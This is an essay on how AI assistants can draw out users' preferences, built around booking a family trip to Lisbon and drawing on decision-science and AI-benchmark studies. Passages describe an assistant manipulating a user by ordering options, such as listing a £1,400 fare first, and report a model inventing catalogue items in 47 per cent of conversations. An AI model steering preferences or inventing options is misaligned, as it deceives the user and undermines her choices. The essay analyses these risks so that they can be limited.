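Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the comparison by calling for a "building code". They describe faults that can occur while people construct a preference and offer guidelines to reduce them. They say the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An assistant that makes a booking while the user is in a meeting has to predict her choice, but when it helps her plan a first trip abroad with small children, it is closer to helping her design a preference.

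Gregory and colleagues had already set out five requirements of this kind, for putting a price on environmental damage. Most of them carry over to the trip:

- The questions should cover every aspect that matters to the person. "Price or comfort?" squeezes sleep, legroom, changes of plane and the landing time into one word, and people tend to overlook what a question leaves out.
- People should be willing to answer. In one study of air quality, 35 per cent of people refused to name a sum or put it at zero, although they said elsewhere that they valued cleaner air highly. A user who won't put a price on her children's sleep may happily pick between two flights.
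- Irrelevant considerations should stay out. In American pollution cases, for example, the law sets aside the question of who is to blame. This requirement carries over least well, since a private traveller may avoid an airline for any reason she likes.
- Facts should stay separate from values. The assistant can look up the landing time and the taxi fare itself, and ask the user only how much she minds arriving with exhausted children.
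- The question should fit the decision. Gregory and his co-authors object to asking the public what they would pay to repair damage when the polluter has to pay for it. If the children's grandparents are buying the tickets, what the user herself would pay is the wrong thing to ask.

To meet these requirements, they propose splitting a value into parts, asking about each part and checking the answers against one another. If the user says a late start matters twice as much as a direct flight, and a direct flight four times as much as a free suitcase, then a late start should matter eight times as much as the suitcase. An assistant can ask her whether it does.

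Afterwards the analyst varies the figures to see whether the result changes. Suppose the user's answers imply that she values avoiding a dawn start at £100 to £200, and avoiding a 1:40 landing at £400 to £600. With fares added, the totals are £740 to £840 for the dawn flight, £880 to £1,080 for the night flight, and £910 for the 11:30 flight. The dawn flight has the lowest total whichever figures in those ranges are right, so the assistant can stop asking. If the dawn and night ranges had overlapped, the assistant could have asked next about the figures behind them.

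The evidence that a code like this improves people's answers is thin. Gregory and his co-authors knew of no one who had used their method to price environmental resources. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply the building code, in which people learn the method and practise it on a familiar decision before turning to the real problem. It was tested on only two people, both managers of oyster habitats, whose answers seemed free of the usual tendency to give too much weight to the most important feature.

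A code also cannot single out one right answer. Gregory and his co-authors accept that every method of eliciting values, including their own, affects those values, so two careful procedures could give the user two different figures. But they can promise a written record of the questions and answers, which she could read and dispute.

### When the assistant shapes what it then satisfies

An assistant can make its user happy with a booking by finding the flight she wants or by getting her to want the flight it found. Suppose it lists a £1,400 fare first, so that £910 for the 11:30 flight looks modest, and she picks the 11:30. She may give the same answer when asked again, enjoy the flight and be glad she took it. Her answer would then pass the tests of stability, later choice and satisfaction. It would also pass the test of reflection, unless she found out how the list was arranged and minded.

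Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from learning or reasoning from changes such as drift or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. A change of the second kind doesn't leave the person better informed, so an assistant can't justify it as progress towards what she wanted all along. An assistant that only serves her current wants may end up manipulating them. They don't think the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is obvious. They propose that general-purpose assistants follow an agreed ideal of what a good assistant does, instead of treating a person's preferences as the target. They think learning the user's preferences is acceptable for a system that only plans trips.

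Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an assistant's influence. It shouldn't deepen conflicts between what someone wants now and their longer commitments, and the person should still endorse the outcome later. It should limit how much and how quickly it changes their preferences, and it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

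The limit on influence is the criterion that detects the doctored list. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to hold after dealing with the assistant with those they would hold under some baseline, and call the distance between the two at time t Δ(t). Each Δ(t) must stay below one cap, and their sum over time must stay below another. Suppose a user searching alone would pay £150 to avoid a dawn flight. After three successive conversations with the assistant, she would pay £180, then £220, then £260. The distances are £30, £70 and £110, which add up to £210. Reflective endorsement isn't enough to detect this influence, because the assistant may also have shaped the person who looks back and approves.

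Kanwal and Tran present no experiments, and they leave the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose. The baseline is the hardest to choose, because even a user who searches alone sees flights in an order that some airline or website picked. Refusing to influence anyone isn't a safe option for an assistant either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from Carroll and colleagues under which an assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend it, even though the family would then not get to Lisbon.

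McKenzie and colleagues offer a more practical test of whether the assistant helps the person decide or steers them towards an outcome it has already picked. By that test, the assistant can legitimately tell the user that the cheap flight lands at 1:40, even if she then spends £430 more. It would fail the test if it dwelt on the tired children and left out the extra £430, even though everything it said would be true. She should also be able to find out why she saw these three flights in this order and still stand by her choice.

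The same test applies to an option the assistant selects in advance. McKenzie and his colleagues report that people who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers favoured donation. A user who finds the 11:30 flight already selected will probably take that as advice, so the assistant should preselect the flight only if it would openly recommend it, and should give its reasons.

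## Seeing the options before answering

An assistant that shows its user three flights can steer her by which three it picks. It could avoid this by showing none and asking what she wants in general terms, but then she has to answer without seeing what she would give up.

Keeping the time of the question fixed helps show how much that matters. Suppose that at breakfast in March the assistant can ask either "price or comfort?" or which of two typical flights she would take, one at £650 at dawn and one at £900 at midday. In both cases August is equally far away and she is equally awake, so if the question with sample flights gets a better answer, it is because she saw the flights.

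### Why "comfort" does not pick a flight

People leave preferences out of a general description because nothing has reminded them of those preferences yet. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *I Want It That Way* with MeetMate, an assistant they built to find times for meetings. MeetMate proposes a time, the organiser accepts it or objects, and each objection becomes a constraint on the next proposal. An organiser may realise that she wants a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. After watching people use MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues concluded that users formed their preferences by judging its proposals. A trial comparing MeetMate with general questions would have been stronger evidence. Still, the Lisbon user is in a similar position, since she would probably not think to mention landing times until she saw a flight that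 landed at 1:40 in the morning.

A general statement can also clash with the speaker's own view of a particular case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe in writing which email addresses a website should accept. One participant, who had presumably not thought of universities, wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu. A language model given such descriptions predicted people's judgments of new addresses slightly worse than it did with no description, though Li and colleagues say this could be noise.

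"Comfort" leaves out how much the user would pay for it, but asking her for numbers instead may not help. Suppose she says that price matters twice as much to her as departure time. Decision analysts would take this to mean that going from the most expensive fare on offer to the cheapest matters twice as much as going from the worst departure time to the best. If fares run from £640 to £660, saving £20 matters twice as much to her as avoiding a dawn departure, so avoiding it is worth £10. If fares run from £640 to £910, the same statement implies that avoiding it is worth £135. To be consistent, she would have to revise her weights whenever the range of fares changed. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people adjust their weights too little. At breakfast the user doesn't know the range,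 so her "twice as much" depends on whatever fares she remembers.

### Features people can state, recognise or learn about

Some general questions are perfectly good. The user can say how many suitcases she is taking without looking at a single flight. Saracay and colleagues sort the features of a product by what a person needs before she can form a preference about them, using categories that economists developed to describe how buyers judge goods. The trip has features of each kind:

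| Economists' name | What the person needs | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Search feature | Only the question | How many suitcases the family is taking |
| Experience feature | Examples to react to | How a 6:10 departure compares with a saving of £270 |
| Credence feature | An explanation | Whether to pay more for one ticket that covers both legs of a connecting journey |

Saracay and colleagues illustrate the categories with hiking boots. A beginner can state her size, budget and preferred colour, but she may not realise that boots vary in width, or that the depth of the lugs (the ridges on the sole) affects which ground she can safely walk on. If a shop assistant asks how deep she wants the lugs, she can only guess. Once someone explains lugs, she can answer and can also judge the boots the assistant recommends.

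In their model, a clarifying question brings out only search features. An example also brings out experience features, and an explanation also brings out credence features, provided the assistant's message mentions the feature.

To see whether real people divide up this way, the researchers gave 25 participants a ten-round questionnaire about buying a sweater. In each round, participants read a direct question about one feature, such as price, material, neckline or shoulder style. They could answer it, say "I don't care", ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help saw either sample items or a short explanation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written, and then had another chance to answer.

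Every participant asked for help at least once in the ten rounds. Forty-four per cent asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, while the rest used only one kind of help. After asking for examples, people stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent after asking for explanations. People needed help with different features. Gender was the only one that every participant treated in the same way, although requests for explanations clustered on a few technical features, such as shoulder style.

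This variation makes it hard to write one list of up-front questions that suits everybody. A frequent flyer can say immediately what a dawn flight is worth to her, while a first-time parent may need to see some fares first. An assistant could get around this in the questionnaire itself by putting a "show me some examples" button next to each general question and letting the user decide whether to click it.

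The study is small, and the researchers recruited by word of mouth, mostly among young people who often use AI tools. Its measure of success is also generous, since any text that a participant typed after seeing the examples counted as a preference, even "blue". The researchers didn't check whether the answer held a week later or led to a sweater that the person liked. They also didn't ask a comparison group the same question twice without examples, so some of the 85 per cent might have come up with something anyway. People who answered directly may also have known less than they seemed to, since Hoeffler and Ariely's students were most confident after easy choices that had taught them little.

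### What assistants do with examples

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, to test whether assistants can help people in this way. It has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each one stands for a real customer, and the item to find is one the customer bought or rated highly. A language model plays the shopper, using only the preferences the shopper has formed so far. The assistant can talk with the shopper for up to five turns, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and it succeeds if the shopper picks the right one.

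Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time.

Part of that fall comes from having to ask shoppers questions. GPT-5.2's results help to separate this from the difficulty people have in describing some features. It scored 57.0 per cent with shoppers who could answer any question about any feature, and 27.7 per cent with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features.

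The assistants showed plenty of examples but described them badly. In 35 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked to hear more about an item and the model repeated features already discussed. When the researchers replaced its descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. None of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked. An assistant could make the same mistake with flights. If it describes the night flight as "£480, direct", the user sees a concrete option but doesn't learn how she feels about landing at 1:40.

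The benchmark cannot show whether examples help people, because its designers programmed simulated shoppers to gain a preference whenever an example mentions the right feature. The evidence for that rule is the sweater questionnaire, and the benchmark measures how well assistants use it. The sorting of features is also rough. Saracay and colleagues inferred it by comparing each customer's past purchases with the whole catalogue. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a view about a book's author, and all 100 clothes shoppers need one before they can want vegan clothes, which a real vegan would not. The five models are also no longer the newest, so the comparison between kinds of shopper is more useful than the scores.

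When the simulated shoppers had formed all their preferences and could read complete descriptions, they picked the right item more often than the assistant did with its top recommendation. This also supports showing people their options.

### Sample fares and real money

Sample fares at breakfast show the user what her choice would look like, but she isn't spending money when she answers. People tend to say they would pay more than they do when the money is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. Researchers measure it by asking some people what they would pay for a product and selling the same product to others, or by asking people what they would pay and then offering them the product for real money.

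Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, combined 77 studies comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, and found that the hypothetical amounts were 21 per cent too high on average. An earlier review of 28 studies, *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by James Murphy and colleagues (2005), found that the typical hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies reported far larger ratios. If the user's answers about sample flights imply that she would pay £270 to avoid the dawn start, the real figure would be about £223 by the first estimate and £200 by the second. If the 11:30 flight costs £250 more than the 6:10, the assistant would book the 11:30 based on her answer, but by either estimate she would have chosen the 6:10 if she had been paying.

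A more realistic question does not necessarily shrink this gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared direct questions, in which people name a price, with indirect ones, in which people choose among products with prices attached and the researcher works out what they would pay. The indirect questions overstated real payments by more, although marketing researchers had often assumed they were more accurate. "Which of these two flights would you take?" is an indirect question, so its resemblance to shopping does not prevent hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products, and flights for four are expensive.

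Asking "price or comfort?" still doesn't help, because the answer doesn't give the assistant an amount. The assistant should treat the answer to a sample choice as a rough figure that is probably too high. Subtracting a fifth every time would be too mechanical, because a fifth is only the average, and the overstatement varies a lot between products and between people.

The assistant could also ask an early question that commits the user's money, such as "If I find a late-morning flight for up to £200 more than the dawn one, shall I book it without checking with you?" The user still hasn't seen the flights, but she is now deciding how to spend her own money. Her answer is a little like the selling price that the casino players named, which bound them before they knew what the wheel would offer. Those players still contradicted themselves with their own money at stake, so real stakes make people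 answer more seriously, but their answers still aren't exact.

### Building an early question out of examples

Researchers who build recommender systems have long used examples to find out what people want. In example-critiquing, the system shows a few options that fit what the user has said, and she comments on them. She might say that a flat is too far from the station. The system adds each comment to her preferences and shows new options.

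Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-critiquing with Suggestions*, improved the choice of examples. If a system shows only the options that best fit what a user has said, she sees little to remind her of what she has left out. They therefore added options that would be the best ones if she had one more preference. Suppose the Lisbon user has said only that she wants a low fare. The cheapest three flights might all leave before seven, so seeing only those would not prompt her to think about departure times. Next to them, the 11:30 at £910 stands out as the flight she would want if she minded early starts. In tests with simulated and real users, such suggestions led people to state more preferences and raised their chance of finding the item they liked best by up to 78 per cent.

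An assistant can do this at breakfast by looking up today's fares, which takes a minute, or using last summer's, and asking about those. But the samples have to be realistic. In CoShop, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items that were not in the catalogue in 47 per cent of its conversations. If an assistant made up a midday flight at £700, the user would think that avoiding the dawn flight costs £60, and she might base her preference on a bargain that doesn't exist.

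A choice between two sample flights also shows only whether the user would pay one particular price difference. Suppose the assistant thinks she would pay between nothing and £400 to avoid the dawn start. A sample pair £200 apart halves that range. If she takes the later, more expensive flight, a pair £300 apart halves it again, and if she then takes the early one, the figure lies between £200 and £300. If the real flights are £270 apart, the assistant still can't tell which one to book. If the real gap were equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and £400, two sample questions would leave the choice open one time in four, and a third would reduce that to one in eight. This assumes she answers consistently, which people in these experiments often don't.

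A general question can cover more cases. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with 388 people, and asked everyone before the decisions that mattered, so timing did not differ. Each person spent five minutes conveying what they wanted from a model that had to recommend articles, check email addresses, or judge when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a description, and others answered questions from GPT-4, which invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open ones such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. For the articles, two more groups judged examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each of their verdicts and how quickly that improved over the five minutes.

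Examples did not work best in every area. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions in all three areas, although the difference was not statistically significant for the stolen loaf. For articles, open questions clearly beat asking people to judge existing articles. For email addresses, invented examples were the only form of questioning that did significantly better than asking nothing.

A plausible reason is that taste in articles follows broad interests, which people can describe. One answer about hobbies applies to hundreds of articles, far more than a verdict on a single article does. Rules for email addresses depend on odd cases that people don't think of until they see one. Planning a family trip involves both kinds of preference, so an assistant could ask general questions about luggage and budget, and show sample flights only to learn how the family weighs sleep against money.

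The contrast between general and concrete questions in this study was also not as sharp as it sounds, because some of GPT-4's yes-or-no questions were quite specific, such as whether stealing a loaf is ethical if it feeds a starving child. Each combination of method and area had only 20 to 30 people. But participants generally found it less demanding to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions than to write a description, which matters when an assistant needs a quick answer from its user.

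### What else to show beside the question

An example is one of several things that can accompany a question. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, found five common ingredients in the questions programs use to get people to label data: the amount of context, its level of detail, the program's uncertainty, the program's own guess, and a request for feedback. In one of their two studies, people labelled their own activities, which a program had tried to recognise. In the other, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work, and the researchers compared their answers with the strangers' own reports.

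Studies like these have an advantage over studies of preferences because an answer can be right or wrong, since the stranger knows which folder the email belongs in. In later experiments, robots asked bystanders for help, a toy robot with recognising the shapes of blocks and a full-sized robot with working out where it was. The same combination of context, guesses and other information produced the most accurate answers in both settings, more accurate than those from the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would work best. Designers of assistants should probably test what they put beside a question too, rather than rely on their own predictions.

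The results don't fully carry over to preferences. If an assistant says "I think you're at Heathrow, is that right?", the user can correct the guess. If it says "I think you'd prefer the 11:30", she may take the guess as advice, and no fact would show either of them to be wrong. Facts about the options, such as the landing time, are safer to include.

### Whether examples tie people to what they have seen

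Sample options can change a user's answer as well as help her give it. A user who sees £650 at dawn and £900 at midday may see £250 as the normal price of a later start, or may reject a £300 difference she would have accepted if the samples had been more expensive.

Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992) showed that adding an option can change how people choose between the existing ones. People asked to choose between two Minolta cameras, at $169.99 and $239.99, split evenly. Another group could also choose a third camera at $469.99. In that group, 21 per cent chose the most expensive camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 22 per cent the cheapest. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share choosing the more expensive one rose from half to 72 per cent. A £1,400 fare among the samples could affect the Lisbon user in the same way.

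Even a number unrelated to a product can affect how much people offer for it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would pay that price and then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those with digits in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others. Nearly all of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the random number changed how much they offered but left their ranking of the products largely intact.

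This effect may be fragile. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for gambles. The camera result is more worrying because it concerns options that people compare directly, which is closer to what an assistant does when it shows sample flights.

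Li and colleagues checked for influence in their own study by comparing the verdicts of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a description. About the same proportion of each group said yes to each new case, so five minutes of examples and questions did not push people as a group in one direction. The check could have missed shifts in opposite directions, which would cancel out in a group average. It also involved no prices, and the experiments on anchoring found their effects in prices.

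People also draw conclusions about a questioner from the options it offers. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that puts away dishes. It has already learned to stack them and is unsure only about how high to carry them. The most informative question might show one movement that keeps the plates low and stacks them, and another that keeps them high and doesn't stack them. A person watching concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. Similarly, if the 6:10 flight has a change in Madrid and the 11:30 is direct, the user may wonder whether the assistant has forgotten that she asked for direct flights. If she picks the 11:30, the assistant can't tell whether she was avoiding the early departure or the change in Madrid.

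Habibian and colleagues had robots choose questions by weighing how much a question would teach the robot against how clearly it showed what the robot had already learned. In simulations and studies with people, these robots learned as quickly as robots that chose questions only for the information they would gain, and people had a better idea of what the robots had learned. For the assistant, this favours showing sample flights that match on everything the user has already settled and differ in what the assistant still needs to know.

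Real fares can sway her too, but the flights she compares at noon are ones she can buy. The assistant supplies the samples at breakfast and could more easily get them wrong.

The assistant can use that freedom to test how much its choice of samples affects her answers. For the outbound flight, it might start with two flights £400 apart in price and narrow the gap until she accepts the later, more expensive one. For the return, it might start with a £50 gap and widen it until she refuses. If both methods suggest that avoiding a dawn start is worth about £200 to her, the figure is fairly safe to use. If they suggest £300 and £120, the assistant knows that she dislikes dawn starts, but it should show her the actual fares before spending £270 of her money to avoid one.

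## How a person's state changes the answer

Suppose the assistant asks the Lisbon user three times to choose between the same two flights, with the same fares and wording. It asks at breakfast in March, at noon that day, and at 3:30 on an August morning, just after her alarm goes off for the 6:10 flight. Any change in her answer must come from her or from how close the flight is. Sample fares make an early question concrete, but they can't make her feel in March what she will feel when the alarm goes off in August.

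People may answer differently in advance than at the moment of choice for two reasons. By the time of the event, a person may be hungrier, colder or more tired than when she answered, or may have got used to something that was new to her. Economists call these conditions her state, and she may predict badly how it will affect what she wants. The drawbacks and pleasures of a choice also matter more to her when they are immediate, even if her state is the same. Many comparisons of early and late answers don't separate these effects. The difference matters because poor prediction is a reason to ask late, while temptation at the moment of choice can be a reason to ask early.

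### Expecting to want later what one wants now

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They think this projection bias may lead people who plan summer holidays in winter to choose places that are too hot. In a cold March, the Lisbon user could decline to pay £15 a night for air conditioning, then regret it in August.

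Their simplest version of the bias is a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is how much a person enjoys c, such as a meal or a flight, in state s. She is in state s′ now, and ũ is her prediction of how much she will enjoy c in state s. The number α measures the bias. She predicts correctly if α is 0, expects to feel exactly as she does now if it is 1, and blends the two if it is in between.

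The amount she would pay to avoid the dawn flight, θ, also depends on her state. Suppose she would pay £100 when she is rested and £400 at half past three with two crying children. If α is 0.5, she predicts in March that avoiding the flight will be worth £250 to her. The 11:30 costs £270 more, so she books the 6:10 and regrets it. If α were 0.4, she would predict £280 and book the later flight.

Asking her at noon instead of at breakfast doesn't solve this, because she is about as rested at both times. The assistant would have to wait until August to ask her in the right state, and by then both flights may be full.

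Loewenstein and colleagues collected evidence for the bias from several areas. In one study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without a transplant. Those who then received a kidney rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those who had not received one rated theirs higher. In another study, people looked at a coffee mug, imagined owning it and said what they would sell it for. They asked for more when the experimenters later gave them the mug. Both studies followed the same people over time, which makes them better evidence than a comparison of patients with healthy people, because the two groups may read the same rating scale differently.

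Noise may be an exception. People tend to expect to get used to it, but they often grow more irritated, so the user could even be wrong about whether the noise in a hotel room above a bar will bother her more or less over time.

The model also gives a reason not to keep asking about a purchase that is hard to undo. Suppose a compact pushchair costs £100, and a family would use it on ten days and get £9 of value a day on average. That comes to £90, so it isn't worth buying. But just after the user has carried a toddler up a hill, it feels worth £14 a day, and with an α of 0.4 she predicts £11 a day, or £110 in all. If the assistant asks once, it will probably be on some other day, but if it asks every evening, she will buy the pushchair if she says yes after a single hard climb. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people who have many chances to buy, and find it harder to return a thing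 than to buy it, will on average buy too much.

### Fruit or chocolate next week

Hunger is a good test of projection bias because everybody has had plenty of practice at predicting it. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to people working in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers approached them either just after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They asked each person to choose a snack for delivery a week later, at one of the same two times of day. The options were fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps.

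A week later the researchers came back at the promised time and, without mentioning the first choice, asked each person which snack they wanted right away. Each of the four groups ended up with 50 people. The last column below comes from the researchers' counts of how many people in each group switched.

| When they first chose | When the snack would come | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the day |
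|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The choices made a week ahead fit projection bias. People who were full when they chose but expected to be hungry knew that hunger would change what they wanted, since 56 per cent of them chose an unhealthy snack, against 26 per cent of those who expected to be full again. They still underestimated the change, because 78 per cent of the people who were already hungry chose one for the same time of day. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full made the opposite mistake, and 44 per cent of them chose an unhealthy snack. Loewenstein and colleagues take the 78 and 26 per cent as what hungry and full people really want. On that reading, the full people's choices were about 40 per cent of the way from what they would want later to what they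 wanted now, and the hungry people's about 35 per cent. This gives an α of 0.35 to 0.4, which is a rough figure because the share of people who choose a snack doesn't measure how much they would enjoy it.

The last column is harder to reconcile with their interpretation. People who were full both times did not have to predict a different level of hunger, yet 26 per cent chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent took one on the day. Across all four groups, about 70 of the 99 people who first chose fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

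Read and van Leeuwen think these people are willing to demand a restraint from their future selves that they won't practise today, rather than that they misjudged their future wishes. They compare them with smokers who promise to stop after one last cigarette, and who know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it.

Read and van Leeuwen describe this with a formula that economists use for impatience. The value of an option is its enjoyment now plus β times all its later enjoyment, where β is below 1. (The full formula also discounts each later period a little more.) In their example, β is 0.5, a healthy option gives 25 units of enjoyment at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one gives 100 and 100. On the day, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person chooses the unhealthy one. A week earlier, all the enjoyment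 is still in the future, so β reduces all of it equally. The healthy option is then worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one 0.5 × 200 = 100, so the person chooses the healthy one.

The same arithmetic could explain why the Lisbon user booked the night flight. She pays for it today, but the bad night comes in August. Suppose β is 0.6 and she would pay £600 to avoid landing at 1:40 if she weighed present and future evenly. When she is about to pay, the bad night counts as only £360 against the £430 she saves, so she takes the cheap flight. If the assistant had asked her in February what to book in March, the saving would also have been in the future and counted as only £258, so she would have chosen the 11:30. This explanation assumes that paying by card feels like an immediate loss, as skipping a Mars bar does, which is far from certain. Asking her at breakfast rather than noon on the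 day she pays would hardly change the calculation.

Asking people at noon also has a drawback, because they are hungry. Laboratory work suggests that hunger makes people more impatient about food, and also about unrelated things, though only about a quarter as much.

### Choosing the salad before lunch

In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) call the option that gives more pleasure straight away a "want" and the one that gives more over all later periods a "should". Their examples are pizza and salad, or an action film and a history documentary. After reviewing 15 years of experiments, they conclude that people lean towards the should when they choose for later and towards the want when they choose for now.

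The same pattern appears in choices of films, where hunger plays no part. In the experiments in *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999), people picked films from a list of light ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and worthy ones, such as *Schindler's List*. About two thirds of the choices for the same evening were light, compared with 37 per cent for the next viewing and 29 per cent for the one after that. People chose several films at once, so some of the fall may reflect a wish for variety.

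Choices about money follow a similar pattern. Milkman and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people imagined choosing between $50 immediately and $100 in six months, and most took the $50. Others chose between $50 in a year and $100 in a year and a half. The larger amount came six months later in both cases, but people were more willing to wait for it when both payments were at least a year away.

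Ordering lunch early seems to have the same effect in ordinary life. In one field experiment, researchers varied whether students ordered lunch before or after a morning class, and those who ordered before class chose meals with substantially fewer calories. Hunger at the time of ordering explained only part of the gap, as one would expect if both projection and impatience affected the choices. The experiment is better evidence than the film study for judging an assistant, because the students got the lunches they ordered and the researchers decided who ordered when.

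The answer someone gives in the moment can still be the right one. Milkman and colleagues point out that the pleasure of acting on a want sometimes outweighs what comes later, which makes the want the better choice. Which answer an assistant should follow depends on the standard it uses to judge answers. If a user says in March that the children should see museums, but on a hot afternoon in August the whole family wants to go to the beach, the assistant should look up the bus to the beach.

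Asking far ahead and asking in general terms may both tilt answers towards what people think they should choose. According to a theory that Milkman and colleagues summarise, people think about distant events in terms of purposes and about near ones in terms of details. For example, someone may think of a salad as healthy when planning a meal but as unfilling when sitting down to eat. "What would you like to do in Lisbon?" already invites an answer about purposes, and more so when asked five months early. Describing sample days, including the queue for the museum and the price of the tram, would remove some of that tilt, though the trip would still be five months away.

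Sometimes a person wants the assistant to hold her to her earlier answer. She may know that she gives in to cheap fares and regrets it at the airport, so she says, "Nothing that lands after midnight, however cheap it is." Milkman and colleagues use the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Read and van Leeuwen distinguish Ulysses, who knew his wishes would change and wanted to overrule them, from a diner who orders too much on an empty stomach and doesn't know that his will change. The assistant can find out whether her early answer is a commitment or a prediction by asking, "If you change your mind when you see the fares, should I go with the new answer?" If she says no, the assistant should hold her to the early answer, and if she says yes, it should drop that answer if she decides otherwise after seeing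 the fares.

An earlier answer may influence people's later choice even when nobody enforces it. Many of the Amsterdam office workers felt that they ought to take the snack they had first named, until the researchers told them they could have any. Among workers who were full on the day, those who had also been full when they first chose, and had therefore planned on fruit more often, took fruit more often. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people hold on to their plans a little, but they didn't set out to test this.

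### Pain relief in labour

The same conflict arises in childbirth, where both answers matter much more than they do with snacks. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women about anaesthesia a month before the birth, at several stages of labour, and again a month afterwards. Before labour and in its early stages, the women generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preference shifted sharply towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, it had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia at their next birth.

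The women changed their minds when strong pain began, and changed back when it was over. Christensen-Szalanski's title refers to discounting, the sort of impatience that β describes, but projection would produce the same sequence. The second change is more surprising, because practice with real trade-offs helped Hoeffler and Ariely's students settle on preferences about noises, and a woman who gave birth a month ago has recent experience of labour pain. Yet her answer then still didn't match the one she gave during labour, so people may find it as hard to remember a state as to imagine one.

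An answer given in pain may be better informed than one given in advance, but there is some evidence against always following it. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) compared 23 women who planned a natural birth and had one with 24 who planned one but asked for an epidural during labour. Those who had the epidural reported much less pain, but 88 per cent of them were less satisfied with the birth.

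The researchers didn't assign the epidurals at random, so the women who asked for them may have been less satisfied because they had harder labours. The likely causes the researchers list include longer labour, more pain than the women had expected, and a feeling of having failed. If the feeling of failure matters, the plan contributed to the dissatisfaction, because a woman who had never said she wanted a natural birth would not have felt she had failed to have one. Asking early can leave someone with a commitment that she later feels bad about breaking, even when breaking it is sensible.

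*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (2013) treats a birth plan as a woman's attempt to make binding choices before labour overwhelms her. It accepts that labour reduces her capacity to decide and communicate, and that staff should respect her plan during it. But it argues that a clear choice she makes in labour should override the plan, so the plan is for times when she can't make one.

### Living wills

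In medicine, the longest-running argument about asking people in advance concerns the care of dying patients. An advance directive is a document in which someone states how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. The best-known form, the living will, lists treatments she would accept or refuse, such as a ventilator or resuscitation. It is a very clear case of asking in advance, since people may fill one out decades ahead, about a condition they have never been in and may never reach.

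How useful it is to ask people in advance depends partly on whether their wishes last. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma and colleagues (2014) were able to calculate the share of wishes that stayed the same for 24 studies. In 17 of them, it was more than 70 per cent. Wishes were steadier among seriously ill people than among older people who were well, and steadier when people refused a treatment than when they asked for one.

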